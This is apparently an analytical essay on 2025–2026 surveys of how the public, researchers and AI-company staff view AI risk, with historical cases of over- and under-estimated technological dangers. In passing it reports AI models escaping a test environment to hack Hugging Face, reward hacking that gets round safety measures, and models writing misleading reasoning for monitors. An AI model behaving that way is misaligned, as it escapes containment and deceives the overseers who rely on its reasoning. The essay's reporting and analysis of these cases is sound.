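Navigator's results differ sharply by sex, use of AI and economic outlook. Men split almost evenly, with 34% more anxious and 35% more hopeful, while women leaned anxious, 45% to 21%. Frequent users of AI leaned hopeful, 40% to 26%, but those who rarely or never used it leaned anxious, 58% to 11%. People who felt uneasy about their finances or negative about the economy leaned anxious, 49% to 23%, while economically confident people leaned hopeful, 44% to 29%.

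These differences could mean that using AI reassures people, or that people who already like it use it more. But Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, close to the half of all Americans who were. This is compatible with Navigator's result, because Navigator asked which feeling was stronger, and a daily user can be worried and still more hopeful than anxious.

Age complicates the link between using AI and views of its impact. In Annenberg's summer survey, 37% of adults under 30 had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, compared with 21% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 47% of the younger group expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of the older group. Gallup (2026) notes that Gen Z adults have become more negative about AI even as they have adopted it.

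### Other countries

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI by international standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025. Across those countries, 59% agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, while 52% said such products made them nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous. North Americans and Europeans tended to be less excited and more nervous.

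Expectations about jobs also differ by country. In the United States, 67% expected AI to eliminate jobs, whereas more than 60% in India, Nigeria and South Korea expected it to create more jobs than it destroys. Attitudes have also shifted over time. Between 2022 and 2025, agreement that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, while India had the sharpest one-year rise in nervousness, at 14 points.

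Some of the contrast may come from who answered the survey. The *AI Index* warns that online samples in emerging economies can contain too many young, urban and educated people. Its warning is about a different international survey, but the same problem could affect Ipsos's results. Ipsos also asked about products and services that use AI, so its results don't measure whether people think future systems could kill everyone.

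### How high AI ranks

People can tell a pollster that they are concerned about any number of issues, but choosing priorities means leaving some out. Political scientists call an issue's rank among a voter's concerns its salience, and AI's salience has risen quickly from a low level. Navigator asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% included AI. The share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October.

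AI was then level with crime and taxes, but well behind the leading issues, which were inflation and living costs (61%), the economy and jobs (44%) and healthcare (41%). Some people who chose the economy and jobs may have been worried about losing work to AI. Even so, most people who are concerned about AI do not put it among their top five issues.

The rise also shows why polls need to measure salience separately from expected harm. Quinnipiac's figure for expected harm hardly changed between March and September, while the share of people giving AI priority was growing. Many of those who now give it priority may have disliked AI for some time before they saw it as urgent.

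### Wording and sponsors

Organizations with a stake in the debate pay for some of the polling, and their questions can favour the answer they want. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), sponsored by a campaign group, asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, and gave building nuclear or biological weapons and blackmailing users as examples. Of 2,000 adults, 63% said yes. The question was only whether this could happen, and the examples made it hard to say no.

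By contrast, the summary of Google's 21-country survey with Ipsos (Ipsos, 2026) stresses that people are excited about many uses of AI. In one question, respondents had to choose between advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI and protecting affected industries through regulation. According to the *AI Index*, 58% chose the advances and 41% the protection. The question had no option for people who wanted regulation to prevent a catastrophe.

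The AI Policy Institute favours regulation, but its June survey of 1,007 likely voters still has some value because it paired most of the policies with the strongest objection to each (AIPI, 2026). Its weakness is that the sample came from opt-in panels.

### Asking for a number

Asking a random sample to estimate the probability of extinction would be much more useful than asking again how concerned people are. The closest substitutes all have limitations.

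The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey in autumn 2025 that asked 2,000 American adults to rate likelihoods from 0 to 100. The institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards. But significant harm could fall well short of extinction, and people who expect safeguards might rate the actual likelihood of harm much lower. The survey also gave respondents long descriptions of advanced AI, including the view that superhuman systems could follow expert-level ones within months or even weeks.

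The Forecasting Research Institute has also asked the public for numerical forecasts, mostly about AI progress. The *AI Index* reports that the public's median forecast was for generative AI to assist 10% of American work hours by 2030, against about 18% among experts. On questions about AI's abilities, the two groups agreed in only 9% of cases, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. This fits Quinnipiac University Poll's March release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Americans' worry therefore does not seem to depend on expecting very rapid progress. Many of them fear scams and lost privacy, which today's AI can already cause.

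Attendees at the Harvard event in March 2026 did estimate the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens humanity, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the same survey before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Kestin and Soares wrote, reports that the median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

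That makes the change look larger than it was. Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine raising their estimates and none lowering them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

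The answer options may also have raised the estimates. People chose from seven ranges, and the middle one, 40–60%, was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which could attract people who had no idea. The lowest, "under 5%", grouped people who thought extinction impossible with those who put its probability at 4%. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, even though the survey was anonymous.

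The event changed more minds than the written warnings about jobs that Anil Menon and his colleagues tested. But its audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and a similar talk might have less effect on people who hadn't chosen to attend. The second survey came right after the event, so it can't show whether the higher estimates lasted.

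## How much danger do the people who build and study AI see?

People who work on AI expect more good from it than the public does, but many of them think it could end in disaster. In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies agreed that the industry should slow down. Researchers have answered several surveys, but most of the evidence about company employees, executives and investors comes from petitions, interviews and social media, which show what some of them think but not how common those views are.

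### More hopeful than the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for Pew Research Center in the second half of 2024. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts were also more likely to think AI would benefit them personally (76%, compared with 24% of the public).

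Experts were less likely than the public to think AI would lead to fewer jobs overall (39% against 64%). But they were nearly twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%), and they worried about as much as the public did about inaccurate information from AI and about biased decisions.

Pew found its experts among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, some of which covered policy or ethics. Most seem to have been men, which would have raised the overall figure, because 63% of the male experts expected a positive effect, compared with 36% of the female experts. With equal numbers of men and women, the figure would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's. Even the female experts were more hopeful than men in the general public, of whom 22% expected a positive effect.

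More recent figures come from regular surveys of superforecasters, members of the public and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, 57.5% of the experts, 69.8% of the superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years.

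The experts' figures in the two surveys are almost identical, but the public's differ by 25 points. Americans probably didn't become that much more hopeful in between, since 18% of Annenberg's random sample were positive in the summer of 2026. Members of the public who answer repeated surveys about AI may be unusually interested in it. So the real gap between experts and the public is probably closer to Pew's 39 points than to the panel's 15.

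Experts also expect AI to matter more than the public does. On average, the panel's experts gave AI a 35% chance of being a "technology of the century" like electricity by 2040, a 24% chance of being a "technology of the millennium" like agriculture, and an 11% chance of having an impact on the scale of the rise of humans. An impact that large could presumably be terrible, so these answers do not mean that experts expect only good.

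Forecasts for the economy differ much less between groups. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial progress in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, somewhat above the typical official or private forecast. Amodei has suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, a much more dramatic view than the median one, even among employees of AI companies.

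The economists also considered a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, they forecast growth of 3.5% a year and expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Their individual answers also varied much more. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Koçak and colleagues likewise traced more of the disagreement about existential risk to beliefs about cause and effect than to forecasts.

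None of these comparisons measures how likely experts think extinction is. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance and great prosperity a 90% chance could reasonably tell Pew that they expect a positive effect.

### Academic researchers

The best-known estimate of researchers' P(doom), a median of 5%, comes from a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that had run smaller versions in 2016 and 2022. The 2023 survey covered researchers who had published at six leading venues, up from two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the journal version of the results, reports that about two thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

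Some researchers reject the survey's approach. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited but declined after reading the questions, many of which he thought assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the survey overstates researchers' concern. But low response rates are common in surveys, and nobody knows whether sceptics were less likely to respond to this one than worried researchers were.

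The 5% median also predates the advances that alarmed many company employees in 2026, so researchers might give a different answer now. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the new results as "coming soon".

Researchers rarely mention extinction when they describe their concerns in their own words. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that collected thousands of written answers. Only 3% of researchers gave existential risk as their greatest worry, and it wasn't among the ten most common concerns. The article's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far, because the question measured priority, as Navigator's question about the public's top five issues did. A researcher who thinks that AI is certain to spread false information and has a 5% chance of killing everyone might well name false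 information first.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* looked for the beliefs behind these differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, about 16% worked in industry and about 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

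The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. They also tended to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and they wanted more caution. People who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about switching AI off, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

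Yet the clusters overlap. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least 20% must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

Field also found that the people least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on.

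Field suggests that better communication should start with these concepts. But the safety researchers in the sample, most of whom came from a fellowship on AI safety, may have been worried about AI before they learned the concepts. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers and about 18 people from industry, which is too few to conclude much about either group.

### Employees of AI companies

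In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It argues that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the systems. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow that process. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind.

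The signatures show that many senior people have this concern, but not how common it is among employees. People could also sign without having a high P(doom), since the statement asks for the option to slow down, which someone could want as insurance against a very unlikely disaster. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that no company would leave on its own, and Matthew Rahtz of Google called the recent pace of progress a shock even after three years of evaluating AI's capabilities.

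On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which models learn from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he decided to leave the industry. He also wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

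Coxon was in a good position to know what colleagues said, but no survey shows how many of them agree. The few people from industry in Field's survey leaned towards thinking catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 out of 5, though they may not have worked at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models). The word "could" can also mean anything from a remote possibility to a strong expectation.

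### 12 September 2026

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly. He had become convinced over the previous few months that addressing the risks fully "requires even more prudence". This was a change from January, when he had called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended that earlier essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

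One reason was an incident that summer, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. Amodei described the AI agents responsible as a swarm that acted like "a fanatically devoted collective" and attacked targets unrelated to its task. He worried that in six to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Unlike most warnings about extinction, this one gives a timeframe, so people will be able to check it.

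Amodei proposed three steps, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes. Each frontier lab would first give independent evaluators employee-like access, including offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately. The labs would then agree, with help from democratic governments, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.

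The last step was to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent.

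Amodei also wrote that democracies could slow down by themselves only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). His plan therefore depends on estimates of both that lead and the danger.

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" on X. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and later said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay's general direction was right but the details needed work.

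The four men may have agreed on less than it seemed. Berkowitz noted that they had not yet settled what "slow" meant. Altman said progress would continue to be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Amodei did not want a complete halt either. The idea of slowing down was not entirely new to them. Anthropic had called for a slowdown or suspension in early June, and Altman had said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had backed mandatory national safety requirements.

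None of the replies included a P(doom). Amodei's account of the hacking incident suggests that his estimate of the danger had risen, but Musk, Altman and Hassabis could have agreed with him for other reasons. For example, a slowdown that binds everyone hurts each company less than slowing down alone.

### The dissenters

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown the following Tuesday. He argued that companies have "a strong natural incentive" to make their models behave because people wouldn't want to use AI agents that fail to do what they ask. He also said companies would face significant liability if their models caused harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He wrote that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months over safety and security without asking anyone else to do the same.

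Zuckerberg acknowledged some danger. He wanted companies to use most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, a concern close to Amodei's. The two men differed mainly over whether each company could be relied on to handle the problem itself. Two of Zuckerberg's senior staff, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and its vice-president of AI research Dawn Song, had signed the July statement, which argues that competition discourages companies from slowing down alone.

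Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, reports that Huang thought companies should pause if they notice a product is unsafe, but otherwise "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Amodei said at the same conference that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value AI could provide even if it stopped improving. If he is right, a slowdown would give up less than it seems, at least for a while. President Trump also opposed the warnings, saying that people were raising things that "won't happen".

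### The November report

Two months later, some employees thought the situation had become worse. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, which were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some employees thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

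The people Mills spoke to described two technical problems. The first arises in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. A more capable model is better at earning the reward by cheating, even if that means getting round a safety measure. Researchers have tried to catch such behaviour by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The second problem is that the most advanced models reportedly show less of this reasoning, and sometimes write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If so, the companies are losing one of their main ways of noticing dangerous behaviour while the risk is growing.

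Anonymous sources can't establish how many employees hold these views, and people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a journalist. But neither company denied the central claim in the replies Mills reports. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. Some employees feared executives would put profits first, and several thought they no longer understood how severe the risks were.

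### Investors and founders

Pollsters have surveyed founders and investors outside the largest labs less. In 2019 the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra, with the journalist Gregory Ferenstein, published a survey of more than 600 American technology entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs were liberal on taxes and redistribution, social issues and globalization, but conservative on regulation, a combination rare among other wealthy Americans. Business interests may partly explain their dislike of regulation, but the researchers argued that underlying values also contributed.

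The survey came before ChatGPT and did not measure fear of AI. A founder can believe a technology is dangerous and still oppose regulating it, if they expect regulators to make matters worse. In 2026, Zuckerberg and Huang still fit the 2019 pattern, trusting companies more than new rules, but OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for government regulation of their own products. It is unclear whether other founders have also moved toward supporting regulation.

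The investors who speak most publicly about AI, such as Andreessen and Sacks, tend to favour speed. On 12 September Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour) or an election-season trick. But two prominent investors are a poor guide to the rest, many of whom have invested in OpenAI or Anthropic.

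### Why the groups disagree

Experts might be more hopeful than the public because they know more about AI. The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel provide some support for this. Most of them did not choose a career in AI or depend on it for a living, yet they were even more hopeful than the experts, so career choice and money are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But superforecasters also differ from the public in many ways, and people with secure professional jobs may have less to fear from AI than cashiers do.

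Knowing more about AI does not always make people more hopeful. In Field's survey, experts who were more familiar with safety concepts tended to be more worried, and at the Harvard event, the people who had heard least about the subject beforehand were the most likely to raise their estimates of the danger. Safety researchers in Field's survey were also slightly less familiar than other experts with some ordinary machine-learning concepts, so the two groups know different things and neither can dismiss the other as ignorant.

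Employees of frontier labs can use unreleased models, so they know things that nobody else does. This may explain why some of them expect trouble so soon. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought there was an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it around 2050. The panel's definition required AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Coxon's colleagues, if he described them correctly, thought that AI could kill everyone by 2030. The panel answered in spring, before the summer's hacking incident, so its members may now be closer to the employees' view. Until outsiders can examine the strongest models, they have to take the employees' account partly on trust.

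Self-selection probably explains a good deal too. People who expect AI to do good are more likely to spend years working on it, and people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to join a safety team. If so, each group held its typical views before it gained its expertise. Self-selection can also happen within a company, where people who come to see the work as reckless may leave, as Coxon did. Those who remain will on average be less worried, or more convinced that they can do some good from the inside.

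People at AI companies have a financial reason to see less danger. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The gap is consistent with that financial motive, although company employees may also know more about the precautions their employers take. Huang has a financial interest too, because Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI.

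Critics of the labs suspect the opposite, that the companies profit from exaggerating the danger. A company that warns its product could take over the internet is also claiming that the product is extraordinarily powerful, which may appeal to investors. The business news site Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". Rules can also help large companies, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford testing and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up can. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have volunteered for mild limits to avoid severe ones, because members of Congress were eager to act and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to outlaw the most advanced AI.

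These motives are plausible for executives, and Sacks's challenge was a fair way to test them. The results by late November were modest. OpenAI had given up a share sale that year, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Both steps probably cost money, but neither shows that frontier AI development had slowed overall.

Marketing explains the other warnings much less well. Coxon gave up his career in the industry to criticize two of its leading companies, and the employees who spoke to Mills complained about their own executives. Many of the researchers who gave extinction at least a 5% chance in 2023 worked at universities and had no AI product to sell. Self-interest is a reason to give somewhat less weight to executives' warnings and reassurances alike, but the researchers' estimates would be just as high if no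 executive had said anything.

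## Have fears and forecasts been too low or too high so far?

People have been too relaxed about some technologies and too frightened of others, and the best-known attempt to count these mistakes can't show which kind is more common. Most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, though a few of the boldest expected it to progress faster. This doesn't show whether they also underestimated the danger.

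### Leaded petrol, recombinant DNA and nuclear power

American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run more smoothly. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies, reports that many experts warned of the health effects at a one-day hearing in 1925, when an equally effective alcohol additive was available. Companies chose lead anyway, and for several decades they and the researchers they paid supplied most of the information about its safety. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people's bodies held hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. Governments then began to phase out leaded petrol, and the lead in children's blood quickly fell.

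Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben (2022) estimated that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. The danger had been seriously underestimated despite warnings. The people who allowed the exposure gave those warnings too little weight, and the companies with the most to lose produced most of the later evidence.

Fear of recombinant DNA turned out to be too high. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. In 1974, Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists to pause the riskiest experiments. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment rules for experiments judged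 riskier. No epidemic followed, and the US National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules from the late 1970s. Since 1982, people with diabetes have used insulin made by modified bacteria.

Nuclear power is harder to classify. Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data estimates that it has caused 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with 24.6 for coal, mostly from air pollution. Her figure leaves out most of the cancer deaths that Chernobyl may cause over the long term. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) estimated these at about 16,000 across Europe by 2065. Nuclear plants have produced roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so adding all 16,000 deaths would raise the rate to about 0.19, which is still less than a hundredth of coal's.

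Avoiding nuclear power can therefore cause deaths. After Fukushima, Germany closed its reactors early, the last of them in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power stations to estimate what would have happened without the closures. They found that coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity, and their 2019 working paper estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. That paper put the total cost to society at about $12 billion a year, but the published version lowered it to between €3 billion and €8 billion, so the death toll may be lower too.

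Some people fear a nuclear accident worse than any so far. Average deaths to date don't show how likely that is, and experts have found it hard to estimate. The Rasmussen report, a 1975 study of American reactors, estimated that each reactor had between a 1 in 25,000 and a 1 in 250 chance per year of an accident like the one that later happened at Three Mile Island. With about 70 reactors running, that meant one such accident every 4 to 350 years on average. The estimate also left out human error. Even so, the record suggests that Germans who preferred coal to nuclear power for safety reasons were mistaken, unless they thought an accident far worse than Chernobyl was fairly likely.

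### Successful precautions and false alarms

Another possible explanation for the safe record of recombinant DNA is that scientists were careful. Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of causing a disaster if nobody regulates it, and strict rules remove 95% of that risk. Under those rules, the chance of disaster is 2.5%, compared with zero for a harmless technology. Disaster is unlikely in either case, so its absence is very little evidence of whether the technology would have been dangerous without the rules.

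To tell an exaggerated fear from a precaution that worked, someone has to find out what happens without the precaution. Biologists did this for recombinant DNA. At the end of the 1970s, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and colleagues put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found that the bacteria hardly ever passed on an infection. A much larger test followed when the rules were relaxed. Thousands of laboratories did experiments that the original rules had restricted, and the feared epidemics didn't happen. That is much better evidence of an exaggerated fear than the lack of epidemics under the strict rules.

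Preserved meat shows the opposite mistake, in which a well-managed risk is taken for a false alarm. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which stop bacon and ham from causing botulism, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. American regulators didn't ban nitrites, but in 1978 they made producers use less and add a form of vitamin C that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the chemicals. Critics later called the episode one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. Hansen and Tickner argue in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that it looks more like good management of a real risk.

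### Four false alarms out of 88

Critics of the precautionary principle, the rule that serious possible harm justifies protective action before there is proof, often say that it leads to many needless regulations. In their chapter of the European Environment Agency's collection, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 alleged examples. They counted one as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk wasn't there.

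Only four of the 88 cases were false alarms that led to government action. American officials planted extra corn in 1971 against a blight that didn't return, and in 1976 they began to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. They also required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin and were slow to allow the irradiation of food. About a third of the cases were real risks, and in another third the science was still uncertain or disputed. The rest included alarms that never led to regulation, such as the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism.

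Four out of 88 is how often complaints that a scare was exaggerated met a strict test, not how often precaution turns out to be needless. Most of the cases came from a few works about exaggerated scares, among them a 1995 book by Aaron Wildavsky, the co-author of *Risk and Culture*. The list therefore misses needless rules that nobody wrote about and justified rules that nobody complained about.

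The test was also very hard to pass, because scientists can seldom show with confidence that a substance is harmless. Hansen and Tickner themselves note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. By that standard, almost no rule against a suspected carcinogen could count as a false alarm. The verdicts can also change. Hansen and Tickner classed mobile phones as undecided, but a 2024 review for the World Health Organization by Ken Karipidis and colleagues found no link between phones and brain cancer.

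The 88 cases first appeared in a 2007 journal article. In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) argued that the article had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. For instance, he said, it treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and statistical associations as proven causes. If Cox is right, some of the "real" risks should be counted as undecided, and others may be false alarms. The true number of false alarms could then be well above four, although his objection doesn't show how far above.

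The agency concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers recognized too late. But it collected the two kinds of cases differently. Its editors and advisers chose the late-recognized dangers as instructive examples, and authors who had already studied them wrote the chapters. For the first volume, in 2001, the editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution and decided that none was suitable. A fair comparison would start with every warning that scientists gave in, say, 1970 and check how each one turned out.

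The swine flu alarm of 1976 was false but still reasonable. In January a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the strain behind the 1918 pandemic, and until then every new strain had caused a major epidemic. The response is easier to criticize. Officials vaccinated 40 million people, some of whom died as a result, although one member of their advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer.

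### Forecasts of what AI could do

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to check because they can be compared with later test scores. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, they expected the best model to reach 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model actually scored about 50%.

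Some forecasters learned from their earlier underestimates. In the contest for 2023, the result on the MATH benchmark fell near the middle of Steinhardt's own predicted range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine-learning researchers also improved by the second year, but that superforecasters still underestimated progress.

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts from its 2022 tournament and found a similar difference. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to four results that later occurred. MMLU is a set of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

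| What happened | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Not every row shows a bad mistake, since it isn't very surprising when an event given a 43.5% chance happens. The four results also aren't independent evidence. Better language models produced all of them, so a forecaster who misjudged language models would have been wrong on all four. But the superforecasters' average was under 10%, which makes bad luck an unlikely explanation.

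The same people expected too much of clean energy, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the specialists' was 600,000. The true figure was 10,000. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend. For AI, experts might have been more accurate if they had relied more on the trend and less on their sense of what was plausible.

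Experts have continued to underestimate how well AI will do on some tests. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in November and December 2025 about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. Two more or two fewer would have changed the score by 13 points, so the forecasting error deserves less weight than the four-year difference suggests.

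### Time horizons

Tests like these stop being useful once models solve nearly all the problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that can keep rising. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the curve predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. Its 80% time horizon is the same measure for an 80% chance.

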